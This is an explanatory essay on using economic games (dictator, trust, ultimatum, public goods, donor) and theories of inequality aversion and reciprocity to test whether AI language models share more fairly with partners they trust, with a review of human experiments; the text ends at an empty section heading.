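# Whether AI systems treat partners they trust more fairly, and what this shows about their values

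## Fairness, trust and the games used to measure them

To study how an AI language model treats others, researchers borrow a method from experimental economics. They describe a sum of money and a partner, who may be a person or a machine, and ask the model to split the money. For example, the model might give away 5 of 10 dollars when the prompt describes the partner as honest, and 2 when the researchers change one sentence to say that the partner has a history of cheating others.

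Fairness here means willingness to give a partner a share one could keep, and the usual yardstick is an equal split. By that yardstick, the model was fair to the honest partner and unfair to the cheat. Sharing more with partners one judges trustworthy is conditional fairness, and it has two possible explanations. The model may follow a consistent rule, such as sharing evenly with people who deal honestly, which many people would defend. Or its fairness may be unstable, so that an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, might have changed the amount it shared just as the sentence about cheating did. The shares of 5 and 2 fit either explanation, so choosing between them requires more than one pair of numbers.

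The choice between them matters in practice once models bargain, lend and allocate for people. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) gives the example of a bank that has a model advise on the size of a loan. The figure implies some level of trust in the applicant, even though nobody asks the model about trust. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) studies what happens when people have a model split money or reject a bad split for them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) points to marketplaces and gig platforms that run on ratings, where an artificial agent would have to judge other parties' reputations and maintain its own. An applicant who gets less under a consistent rule can at least learn the rule, correct a false record or argue that the rule is wrong,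 which is impossible when the amount changes with the phrasing.

### The six games

In the **dictator game**, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to keep and how much to give to a second player. The recipient can neither refuse nor repay the gift, so a selfish player gives nothing. Researchers usually interpret giving as altruism or fairness, but *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023), a review of these methods, warns that people may give the same amount because they dislike inequality or are simply following a norm.

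The **ultimatum game** adds a veto. A proposer offers a split, and if the responder refuses it, both get nothing. A responder who refuses a low offer gives up what was offered, so the refusal is decent evidence of concern for fairness. A generous offer is harder to interpret, because the proposer may be fair or may only fear a refusal.

In the **trust game**, a sender decides how much of a sum, typically 10 dollars, to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled sum to return. Sending can reveal trust because the sender may not get the money back, and returning can reveal trustworthiness because the receiver could keep the money instead.

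Two players in a **prisoner's dilemma** each choose to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls each player's payoff "reward" if both cooperate and "punishment" if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets "temptation" and the cooperator gets "sucker". Temptation exceeds reward and punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff, so defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. Cooperating in a single round therefore reveals a motive other than self-interest, but a player may defect out of either greed or self-protection, and over many rounds even cooperation can be strategic.

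The **public goods game** extends the same conflict to a group. Each member decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor greater than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. In a group of four with a factor of two, each contributed dollar returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so contributing shows a willingness to cooperate. Contributions that rise and fall with those of the others show conditional cooperation, which means cooperating more when others cooperate or seem likely to.

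In the **donor game**, also known as the donation game, a donor decides whether to pay a cost *c* so that a recipient gains a larger benefit *b*. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave every player a public score that rises by one with each act of help and falls by one with each refusal, and donors used the recipient's score to decide whether to help. Help given when nobody keeps score shows generosity, but a donor who is being watched may help to gain a good reputation.

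The donor game also shows the difference between direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how they treated you, and indirect reciprocity, which means treating them according to how they treated others. The cheat in the opening case had done nothing to the model, so giving the cheat a smaller share would be indirect reciprocity, if it is reciprocity at all.

A person who gives away money in these games has less of it afterwards, but a model playing for itself loses nothing outside the text of the prompt. A model playing for a user gives away the user's money, so a small gift may reflect loyalty to the user rather than a judgement of the partner.

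### Trusting a partner, repaying a partner, being fair to a partner

Trust is a willingness to put something at risk on the expectation that a partner will act well. This definition follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody takes a risk on him.

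Trustworthiness is how well the trusted party actually repays trust. The trust game measures it by the fraction returned. Fairness differs from both trust and trustworthiness because it requires no risk and no earlier favour.

A model can distrust a partner and still be trustworthy and fair towards it. Imagine a model that plays three separate games with a partner known to cheat. As sender in a trust game, it passes nothing because it doesn't trust the cheat to return anything. As receiver, it is trustworthy. The cheat sends 5 dollars, which the game triples to 15, and the model returns half. As dictator with 10 dollars, it is fair and gives the cheat 5. These choices are consistent, and most observers would consider a person who made them sensible and rather decent. Sending little in a trust game is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model is unfair.

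When applied to a model, the word "trust" describes the model's choices, not any feelings it may have. Lerman and Dover use the term "emulated trust" for the trust that a reader can infer from the output.

Perceived trustworthiness, the judgement a player forms about a partner before choosing, usually has three parts. Competence, which Mayer and colleagues call ability, is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is the partner's wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues show how these can differ with the example of a would-be mentor, who may be honest but lack the knowledge to help, or be both honest and able but care too little about the protégé to keep a confidence. A fourth factor, the general propensity to trust, belongs to the truster and exists before they know anything about the partner.

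The distinction between the parts of trust matters because a description can lower one without changing the others, and different decisions depend on different parts. Lerman and Dover varied the three parts separately across five decisions: rating a manager, sizing a loan, donating to the founder of a nonprofit, joining a guided trip and leaving children with a babysitter. A clumsy but honest borrower is a poor risk for a loan, but clumsiness should not matter in a dictator game, where the recipient has nothing to do. A partner's history of cheating others bears mainly on integrity. If a model cut its dictator gift just as sharply for an incompetent partner, it would be reacting to bad descriptions in general.

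### Why money sent in a trust game is partly an investment

A little arithmetic shows the difference between the trust game and the dictator game. A sender with 10 dollars who passes *x* keeps 10 − *x*. The receiver holds 3*x* and returns a fraction *r* of it, so the sender ends with

10 − *x* + 3*rx* = 10 + (3*r* − 1)*x*.

Sending pays whenever *r* exceeds one third. A sender who cares only about expected money and expects an honest partner to return half passes all 10 dollars and ends with 15. The same sender expects a cheat to return a tenth, which would leave 3 dollars after passing everything, so the sender passes nothing. A sender with no concern for fairness therefore treats the two partners very differently.

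In the dictator game, the rules set *r* to zero for everyone, so a purely selfish player gives nothing to either an honest partner or a cheat. If a player gives the two different amounts, the difference must come from a view of what each deserves, a wish to punish, a norm, or noise.

Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, used three treatments to separate trust and reciprocity from generosity. One group played the trust game. A second group made the same sending decision, with the transfer still tripled, but receivers could return nothing. These senders could not expect anything back, so the extra amount sent in the first group measures trust. In a third group, receivers started with the same sums as receivers in the first, but no sender had chosen to give them anything, so they had no kindness to repay. The extra amount returned in the first group therefore measures reciprocity,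 as distinct from the generosity receivers would have shown anyway. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had language models make the sending decisions from the first two treatments, with 10 dollars and a tripled transfer in both games.

The amount a sender gives depends on other things besides the return they expect. Bartoš and Levely list attitudes to risk, a wish to increase the total and a particular dislike of betrayal. Xie and colleagues describe a pair of games that separates betrayal from ordinary risk. In both, a player can take a safe 10 dollars each or take a chance on 15 each, with the danger of ending up with 8 while the other player gets 22. The other player decides the outcome in one version, and a lottery decides it in the other. A player who needs better odds to take the chance with a person than with a lottery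 minds being betrayed as well as losing money.

Experiments called "dictator games" use different rules, which change how much a player must give to split the money equally. In the plain version, an equal split of 10 dollars means giving 5. If the transfer is tripled and the recipient starts with nothing, giving 2.50 leaves both players with 7.50. Cox gave both players 10 dollars at the start, so they began equal and every dollar sent made them less equal. Depending on the rules, giving 2.50 could therefore be stingy, exactly equal or generous, so comparing models across experiments without checking the rules is likely to mislead.

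### Responsiveness and average generosity

Responsiveness is a player's average gift to a trusted partner, *g*(T), minus its average gift to a distrusted one, *g*(D), all else equal. Average generosity is the mean of *g*(T) and *g*(D). Five imaginary models playing the plain dictator game with 10 dollars show how a model can score high on one measure and low on the other.

| Imaginary model | Gift to honest partner | Gift to cheat | Average generosity | Responsiveness |
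|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Never shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives everyone a quarter | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Shares equally, but only with the honest | 5 | 0 | 2.50 | 5 |
| Gives little, and less to the cheat | 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 |

The model that always shares and the model that never shares both score zero on responsiveness, even though they behave in opposite ways. The model that gives everyone a quarter has the same average as the one that shares only with honest partners, so an experiment that reported only averages would miss the difference. The last row shows that responsiveness is limited by how much a model gives the partner it trusts. If it gives that partner 2 dollars, its responsiveness cannot exceed 2, however low its opinion of the dishonest one.

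Responsiveness can also be measured in the donor game. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), a strategy is a pair of probabilities, that of helping a recipient with a good reputation and that of helping one with a bad reputation. Responsiveness is the first minus the second. Lin and colleagues let the donor choose any level of help from none to full, which can show small differences that a yes-or-no choice would hide.

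The "all else equal" condition in the definition is hard to meet. From the sentence about cheating, a reader may also infer that the cheat is richer or will spend the money badly. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so two gifts may differ by chance, and researchers need many runs to interpret a gap. Some researchers also ask models to play invented characters. Xie and colleagues gave their models 53 personas with names, jobs and backgrounds, which makes the choices more varied but makes it less clear whether a gift reflects the model or the character it plays.

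Measuring responsiveness in both the trust game and the dictator game helps to separate expected repayment from other motives. Suppose a model sends 8 dollars to the honest partner and 1 to the cheat in a trust game, and gives them 5 and 3 in a matching dictator game, where nothing is returned. Its responsiveness, the difference between the two amounts, is 7 dollars in the trust game and 2 in the dictator game. On the rough assumption that motives add up, expected repayment accounts for 5 of the 7 dollars, and only the remaining 2 are evidence about fairness.

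### What different kinds of evidence can show

If an AI system treats partners differently depending on how much it trusts them, that alone does not show whether it is following a rule. Formal theories of fairness and reciprocity help because they predict in which games a player with a given motive would give a distrusted partner less. Researchers can then identify choices that fit none of these motives. They can also compare the system's choices with those of people in experiments, though a model could match human averages for different reasons.

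Experiments that describe or label the partner best isolate how a model responds to a partner's trustworthiness, since the researcher can change one phrase and hold the rest fixed. They are also the easiest to misread, because a model may give less to a partner described as a cheat simply because cheats usually get less in stories. Games repeated with the same partner test direct reciprocity, since the model has to infer trustworthiness from the partner's conduct. However, future rounds also give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Reputation experiments test indirect reciprocity, and can also show whether a model distinguishes a partner who refused to help a cheat from one who refused to help anybody.

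Observations of assistants in use have much less of this control, but they involve real requests. Surveys measure what people consider acceptable. Niszczota and Antoniou, for instance, asked participants to rate the appropriateness of eleven ways of splitting 10 pounds when the divider was either a person or a model acting for a person. Such ratings can show whether people would accept a given split from a model, but not how a model would split the money.

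The last kind of evidence comes from comparing a model's stated values with its revealed preferences. A stated value is what a model says it holds or would do, or what its developer says it should do. A revealed preference is what the model's choices in concrete cases suggest it favours. If a model claims to treat everyone equally but gives the cheat 2 dollars, its choice conflicts with its stated value. The same choice is consistent with a claim to share equally with honest partners, but that consistency would be in doubt if the model gave 5 dollars when the cheat was described in different words.

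## Theories of why a fair agent might share less with a distrusted partner

Distrust can lower what an agent shares in three ways. The agent may expect the partner to return less in the current game (the belief route). It may care less about a partner it thinks badly of (the preference route). Or it may share to win favours in later rounds and doubt that this partner will repay them (the strategic route). All three make sharing depend on who the partner is, but only the preference route changes how much the agent values the partner's share.

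### Expecting less back

In a trust game that triples the transfer, the sender gains only if the receiver returns more than a third of what arrives. On average, people return slightly more than that. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a mean human return of 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. A sender who passes 10 dollars to an average receiver gets back 0.372 × 30 = 11.16 dollars, a gain of 1.16. If a bad report lowers the expected fraction to 0.2, the sender can expect only 6 dollars back, a loss of 4. The break-even fraction is only about a third of a standard deviation below the human mean, so even mild doubt can lead a sender to expect a loss.

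A sender who cares only about expected money switches abruptly at one third, sending 10 dollars to partners expected to return 0.5, 0.4 or 0.35 and nothing to a partner expected to return 0.32. If a model's transfers fall gradually as the partner's record gets worse, expected money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Dislike of risk might explain it, as might random variation in the model's answers near the break-even point.

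Researchers can also measure what a model expects a partner to return separately from how much it chooses to send. Yan and colleagues showed each of 20 models five past exchanges and asked what fraction the receiver would return next time. They used the answer to generate five new exchanges, showed the model those, and repeated the cycle 30 times. Five exchanges carry little information, so the answers drift towards whatever the model assumes without evidence. GPT-4.1's assumptions came closest to human behaviour, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns than people give. A model with such low expectations might send little to everyone, so a report that a partner had cheated could not reduce the amount much further.

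### A fixed dislike of inequality

The best-known formula for fairness leaves the partner's character out altogether. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, whoever the other person is. If player *i* gets *x_i* and player *j* gets *x_j*, player *i*'s utility is

*U_i* = *x_i* − α max(*x_j* − *x_i*, 0) − β max(*x_i* − *x_j*, 0).

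The weight α measures envy, the pain of having less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the pain of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt, and that β is between 0 and 1, since a player with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

Consider a dictator with 10 dollars who gives *g*, up to an equal split. The dictator keeps 10 − *g* and is ahead by 10 − 2*g*, so

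*U* = 10 − *g* − β(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*.

Utility rises with *g* only if β exceeds 0.5, so the dictator gives 5 when β is above that value and nothing when it is below. But in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 percent of people gave nothing, 20 percent gave half, and the other 60 percent gave something in between. To allow for intermediate gifts, Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting guilt grow more than proportionally with how much more the dictator has than the recipient.

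The threshold also depends on the rules of the game. If the experimenter triples the gift and the recipient starts with nothing, each dollar given narrows the gap by four dollars, so a dictator with any β above 0.25 will equalise the payoffs.

With fixed weights, the honest partner and the cheat receive the same gift in any dictator game. The same agent can still treat them very differently in a trust game. Suppose both players start with 10 dollars and the sender passes *x*. If the receiver returns a fraction *r* below two thirds, the sender gains (3*r* − 1)*x* in money but falls behind by (4 − 6*r*)*x*. Sending is worthwhile only if

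*r* > (1 + 4α) / (3 + 6α).

A sender without envy needs one third back, one with α = 0.5 needs half, and one with α = 1 needs about 56%. An agent that would split any sum equally as dictator may therefore send nothing to a partner it distrusts, even though its values have not changed. The formula also shows a weakness in the theory. At the average human return of 37.2%, only a sender with α below about 0.07 would send anything, so people who trust an average stranger must have almost no envy or some motive that the theory omits.

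### Envy and guilt weights estimated for models

Researchers have estimated these weights for several language models, most of them small or old. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) had models such as GPT-4 play both sides of the ultimatum game in 56 settings, with 100 runs of each. They estimated higher guilt weights and lower envy weights than in people. However, LLaMa 2 13B refused every offer, so its estimated envy weight was enormous. They also found that most of the models did not show consistent economic behaviour across settings, so a single pair of weights may describe them poorly.

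Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, measured the pattern in Gemma-7B, a small model from Google. They estimated its envy parameter (α) at about 0.454 and its guilt parameter (β) at about 0.542. Typical human values are 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt, so Gemma reverses the usual human order by weighting guilt above envy.

Taken at face value, a guilt weight of 0.542 means that Gemma would give half the money in a plain dictator game, but lowering the weight by 0.05 would change the predicted gift from 5 dollars to nothing. The estimate also comes from ultimatum games, where proposers have another reason to offer a good share because the responder can refuse the offer. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that a proposer with no guilt, facing responders like those in human experiments, should still offer about a third of the money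 to avoid a refusal. Some of what looks like guilt in Gemma's offers may therefore be an attempt to avoid refusal.

The envy estimate is also doubtful because the possible offers were coarse. Corazzini and colleagues allowed only whole-number offers from pools of 2 to 10, and Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with envy α refuses shares below α/(1 + 2α), or about 24 percent of the pool when α = 0.454. The smallest positive offer in a pool of 4 is already 25 percent, so a model that accepts almost anything could seem mildly envious.

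Fehr and Schmidt suggest that a better test of their theory would be to estimate a person's weights in one game and use them to predict the same person's choices in another. For Gemma, that would mean playing a dictator game with several partners. If it gave half to an honest partner and nothing to a cheat, no single value of β could fit both choices. Fehr and Schmidt think people probably weigh inequality differently with a friend than with a stranger in a business deal, but their formula doesn't specify how the weights should change.

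### Caring more about kind people

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, offers a rule for that change. Each player has a coefficient *a* between −1 and 1, positive for altruists and negative for the spiteful. Player *i* values each dollar that goes to player *j* at

(*a_i* + λ*a_j*) / (1 + λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the partner's own altruism matters. With λ = 0 the player treats everyone alike. As λ rises, the weight moves towards an average of the two players' coefficients. Player *i* usually cannot observe *a_j* and has to rely on a belief about it.

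In a dictator game with tripled gifts, giving a dollar costs the dictator $1 and brings the partner $3, so the dictator gains from giving when the weight on the partner exceeds one third. If the dictator has *a_i* = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the weight on an equally altruistic partner (*a_j* = 0.4) is (0.4 + 0.2)/1.5 = 0.40. Each dollar given is then worth $1.20 to the dictator, who gives everything. The weight on a selfish partner (*a_j* = 0) is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, so each dollar given is worth only 80 cents and the dictator keeps everything. The dictator is indifferent between giving and keeping when *a_j* = 0.2.

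In Levine's theory, a dictator's own altruism and the rule it follows stay the same whether or not it trusts its partner. Only its belief about the partner differs, and nobody expects anything back. Conditional fairness is therefore a stable value, and a description of the partner is enough to trigger it, because players care whether their opponents are "nice people" rather than whether they have played fairly. A description that doesn't affect beliefs about the partner's altruism should not change how much the dictator gives, so Levine's rule could not explain a model giving less to a clumsy but kind recipient.

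Levine needed λ because fixed altruism could not explain both sides of the ultimatum game. In his data, about half of the proposers, the middle type in his model, demanded roughly 6 of the 10 dollars. To match how often responders refused demands of 7, responders of that same type had to be indifferent between accepting 3 dollars and refusing. With a fixed weight *a* on the other player's payoff, that means 3 + 7*a* = 0, so *a* = −3/7, which is rather spiteful. But a proposer that spiteful would do better by demanding 7 (worth 3.71 to him) than 6 (worth 3.43). A positive λ removes the contradiction because the responder takes a demand of 7 as a sign of spite and so puts less weight on the proposer's payoff.

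Levine's preferred estimates are λ = 0.45 and a population in which 28 percent are altruists with a coefficient of 0.29, 52 percent have a coefficient of −0.22, and 20 percent have one of −0.9. Even the altruists are less generous than the dictator in the example. When two of them meet, each values a dollar for the other at only 29 cents, too little to make a tripled gift worthwhile. An altruist who meets one of the most spiteful players puts a weight of about −0.08 on that player's money, and would pay up to about 8 cents to make that player a dollar poorer.

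Levine's theory can't explain why many people give in the plain dictator game. Each dollar given costs the giver a dollar, so giving requires a weight above 1 on the partner's payoff, which Levine's limits on *a* rule out. Levine concedes this and suggests that very altruistic players are close to indifferent and choose partly at random. That explanation is weak for an agent that regularly gives half, as a language model might. Combining Levine's theory with Fehr and Schmidt's, by making the guilt weight depend on beliefs about the partner, would predict an even split with honest partners and nothing for cheats, but none of them proposes this.

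Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* replaces the sliding scale with a threshold. People get angry at others who show less than a minimum level of altruism. Rotemberg argues that this explains the results of both ultimatum and dictator games, with more plausible parameters than Levine's or Fehr and Schmidt's. A model following such a rule might give the same amount to an unusually altruistic partner as to an ordinary one, and give less only to a partner it judged to fall below the minimum.

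### Answering kindness with kindness

Levine's players respond to what a partner is like. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, has them respond to what the partner is doing to them and why. His measure of how kind player *i* is to player *j* is

*f_i* = (*j*'s payoff − *j*'s equitable payoff) / (*j*'s highest possible payoff − *j*'s lowest).

The equitable payoff is halfway between the best and the worst that *j* could get without any waste. For someone dividing 10 dollars, giving 5 scores zero, giving everything scores 0.5 and giving nothing scores −0.5. An equal split is thus neither kind nor unkind. Player *i* then maximises

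*U_i* = own money + (*j*'s believed kindness) × (1 + *f_i*).

If *i* believes that *j* is being kind, *i* gains utility from being kinder to *j* (raising *f_i*) and will give up some money to help. If *i* believes that *j* is being unkind, *i* gains utility from lowering *f_i* and will pay to harm *j*. Because kindness has fixed limits and money does not, self-interest outweighs both motives when the stakes are large enough.

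In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 4*X* if they cooperate and *X* if they defect, and a lone defector gets 6*X* while the other player gets nothing. When each expects cooperation, each sees the other giving up 2*X* to help, which the model scores as a kindness of 0.5. With kindness included, cooperating is worth 4*X* + 0.75 and defecting 6*X* + 0.25, so both cooperate as long as *X* is below one quarter. When each expects defection, both defect. A player gives up only *X* by cooperating with a defector, compared with 2*X* by cooperating with a cooperator, so distrust lowers cooperation here through ill will rather than by increasing the sacrifice needed to help.

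Rabin then removes player 2's choice, so that player 2 can only cooperate. Player 1 now always defects, because someone who had no alternative did no favour. The recipient in a dictator game also has no move, so their kindness is zero by definition, and a history of cheating other people does not change it. Rabin's dictator therefore keeps everything, whoever the recipient is. Rabin also describes a version with some unconditional altruism, which can produce gifts, but an honest recipient and a cheat would still get the same amount. Under this theory, a description of the partner matters only if the partner has a move and the description changes what the player expects the partner to do, or why.

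If the sender in a trust game passes 10 dollars and expects 6 of the 30 back, the receiver's kindness by Rabin's measure is (6 − 15)/30 = −0.3. This gives the sender a reason to send less, in addition to the expected loss of money. Even the average human return of 11.16 scores below zero. In an example about two business partners, Rabin notes that trusting someone in order to make money does not count as kindness, so his theory predicts no reward for that trust. He finds this implausible and suggests that later theories might add a wish to reward trust.

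There is some direct evidence that intentions matter. Fehr and Schmidt describe an ultimatum experiment in which either the proposer or a random device chose the offer. Some responders refused unequal offers in both cases, which fits a plain dislike of inequality, but responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen. Other experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite found no effect of intentions, so the size of this motive is uncertain even in people. Neither Rabin's theory nor the ultimatum experiment deals with a partner who has wronged only third parties. Punishing such a partner requires a rule for judging reputations, and Levine's theory includes only a crude one, through the belief about *a_j*.

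### Sharing to be repaid later

A selfish agent may share today because it expects a favour tomorrow. Suppose that helping costs 1 dollar and gives the partner 3, that another round follows with probability *w*, and that the partner returns the help with probability *q*. Looking one round ahead, helping pays if 3*wq* exceeds 1. If *w* is 0.9, 3*wq* is 2.16 for an honest partner with *q* = 0.8 and 0.54 for a cheat with *q* = 0.2, so the agent helps only the honest partner. In a round that both players know to be the last, *w* is zero and helping either partner loses money, so the agent treats them the same by cutting the honest partner's share to the cheat's level.

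Levine's analysis of the centipede game shows how long this motive can look like kindness. Two players take turns either grabbing 80 percent of a pot, which leaves the rest to the other player, or passing, which doubles the pot. If both players were selfish and knew this about each other, the player with the last move would grab, so the other would grab one move earlier, and so on back to the first move. In the experiment Levine studied, only 8 percent of first players grabbed on the first move. At the last move, about 18 percent of players passed, which left them with $1.60 and gave the other player $6.40, when they could have taken $3.20 and left $0.80.

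The 18 percent who passed on the last move had nothing to gain from it later, so their choice is evidence of altruism. Earlier passes are ambiguous because selfish players could also profit from them. One move earlier, a selfish player could take $1.60 for certain, or pass and expect 0.18 × $6.40 + 0.82 × $0.80, about $1.81. A few altruists at the end therefore make it profitable for selfish players to behave generously until then. For the same reason, Fehr and Schmidt test their theory on the final period of repeated experiments where they can. A model's generosity towards a trusted partner in the middle of a long game could likewise come from altruism or self-interest.

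Strategy can also favour a distrusted partner. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who expects a spiteful responder has a reason to offer more, because that responder is more likely to refuse a low share. If a model gave a hostile partner a larger share in the ultimatum game and a smaller one in the dictator game, where the partner cannot refuse, its choices could still be consistent. It could dislike the partner in both games but offer more in the ultimatum game to avoid a refusal.

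### Telling the routes apart

The table shows the responsiveness we would expect from each motive alone. The last column assumes a game in which players take turns giving, know which round is last, and are not being watched.

| Motive | One-shot dictator game | One-shot trust game, as sender | Final round of a giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: money expected back | None | Positive if only the trusted partner is expected to return more than a third | None |
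| Preference: fixed dislike of inequality | None | Positive, but only through beliefs about returns | None |
| Preference: regard for altruistic partners | Positive if the experimenter multiplies gifts enough | Positive | Positive if each gift is worth enough to the partner |
| Preference: answering kindness | None | Positive if the distrusted partner's expected return seems unkind | Positive if the partner was unkind in earlier rounds |
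| Strategy: favours in later rounds | None | None | None, after positive responsiveness in earlier rounds |

The one-shot dictator game separates the motives best, because expected returns or future favours cannot explain why an agent gives a distrusted partner less. Cox applied the same logic to the trust game by comparing how much people send when the receiver can return money and when the receiver cannot. The final round of a trust game separates the motives less well. The sender no longer has a strategic motive, but the receiver can still return money, so the sender's beliefs about how much will come back can still affect how much they send.

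A game's wording can also change behavior by changing beliefs. Fehr and Schmidt mention that people contribute more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when it is called the "community game" than when it is called the "Wall Street Game". They explain this by saying that the first name makes people more optimistic about the other players. Responding to the name in this way is consistent, though perhaps mistaken. That explanation doesn't apply to a dictator game, where the recipient does nothing. If renaming a dictator game changed how much a model gave while the description of the recipient stayed the same, none of the three routes would explain the change. They also wouldn't easily explain a model that gave a cheat much less than an honest partner in a dictator game but sent both the same amount in a trust game, where distrust can lower the transfer in more ways.

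## Experiments on people

Most people cooperate more when others cooperate, but a minority give nothing regardless of what others do. Researchers compare language models with the people in the experiments that found this. The experiments also help show how much belief, preference and strategy each explain people's behavior, though some of the best-known ones cannot separate the three.

### Answering what others contribute

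*Are people conditionally cooperative* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured conditional cooperation among 44 students in Zurich, who played a public goods game once in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens. Each token put into the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the contributor 0.6 tokens and earned the other three a total of 1.2.

The students made two decisions, one of which was an ordinary contribution. For the other, they filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20, that the rest of the group might contribute. Economists call this the strategy method, because the player states a whole strategy instead of a single move. A die roll then picked one member of each group, and that member's table counted along with the other three members' ordinary contributions.

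Suppose those three contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth student had written 5 in that row. The pot then holds 23 tokens and each member receives 9.2, so the fourth student ends with 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2. Writing 0 would have left that student with 27.2. Cooperating cost the student 3 tokens, with no chance to recover them later because the group never played again.

Each row fixes what the others contributed, so a selfish student would write 0 in every row, whatever they believed about the others. If a student's entries rise with the others' contributions, neither beliefs nor strategy can explain the increase, so it shows a preference.

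Half of the students filled in rising tables. In *Conditional cooperation* (2018), Thöni and Volk later pooled the data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations. They tightened the definitions of the types and found the original pattern largely stable. The pooled shares below are as reported in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026).

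| Type | Zurich, 44 students | Pooled replications |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators: give more as others give more | 50% | 61.3% |
| Free riders: give nothing in any row | 30% | 19.2% |
| Hump-shaped: give more up to a point, then less | 14% | 10.4% |
| Other patterns | 7% | 9.1% |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators in Zurich gave exactly the others' average. Most of the rest gave somewhat less, and only 11.9 percent of all the conditional cooperators' entries were above that average. A model that gives a little less than its partners is therefore behaving much like people do.

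Fehr and Schmidt's fixed dislike of inequality, which does not depend on whether the others are kind, can also produce a rising table, so such a table does not show that the student judged anyone's character. With four players, their formula averages a player's guilt over the three others. If those three all gave the same amount, each token the fourth player gives, up to that amount, costs that player 0.6 tokens and reduces the player's lead over each of them by one token. A player with a guilt weight above 0.6 therefore matches the others, and a player with a lower weight gives nothing.

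Distrust affects the ordinary contribution, for which students had to guess what the others would do. A conditional cooperator who expects little from the group gives the amount in one of the table's low rows. The entries in the table express the person's values, and the choice of row depends on what they believe about the group. Someone can therefore give 10 tokens to one group and 2 to another while following the same table.

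To check whether the tables were stable, Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students to fill in a hypothetical table again after the experiment, and the answers were almost identical. This is good evidence of a consistent rule, although the students might have remembered their first answers or wanted to look consistent. Confusion about the rules, which some economists think explains cooperation in such games, is less likely here because every student first answered ten control questions correctly.

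### What happens over many rounds

When groups play repeatedly, average contributions usually fall. Fischbacher and colleagues explain this without assuming that people's values change. If everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, for instance, an initial contribution of 10 tokens becomes 8, then 6.4, then about 5. Contributions can therefore fall even when people apply the same slightly selfish rule in every round.

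Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, followed the process among 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages. Anonymous groups of five played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Each player received 12 lempiras per round, in a region where a typical cash income is about 50 lempiras a day. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group, so each lempira contributed returned 0.4 lempiras to the player who gave it, the same rate as in Zurich.

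Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. But most players settled early into contributing an average of either about 4 lempiras or about 9, and they seldom switched. A village had an even chance of finishing with high contributions when about 60 percent of its players started above 5.75 lempiras. Papamichalis and colleagues interpret this as a critical mass, in which early cooperation encourages more. But players saw only the results of their own group of five, so the village pattern may partly reflect generous people starting high and staying there.

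Estimates of how strongly the villagers responded to each other depend on the statistical method. In a model that allows for differences between players, groups and villages, the previous contributions of a player's group had no detectable effect. With a second method, the estimated effect was almost exactly one lempira for every lempira the group gave in the last round. This method uses the group's contributions from two rounds ago to predict those in the last round, then measures how players respond to the predicted part. It works only if contributions from two rounds ago affect a player solely through the last round, which isn't true of a player who remembers both rounds. The Zurich tables are better evidence of how much people adjust to others, even though the sample was much smaller.

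Some people do not seem to follow a steady rule. Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games and classed 21.4 percent as "Switchers", who often go back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Earlier studies had put many such players into leftover groups with names such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues inferred the intention to switch from a statistical model, and a different model might reveal a hidden rule. Still, if a language model's cooperation rises and falls for no obvious reason, that alone does not set it apart from people.

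### How much people send and return

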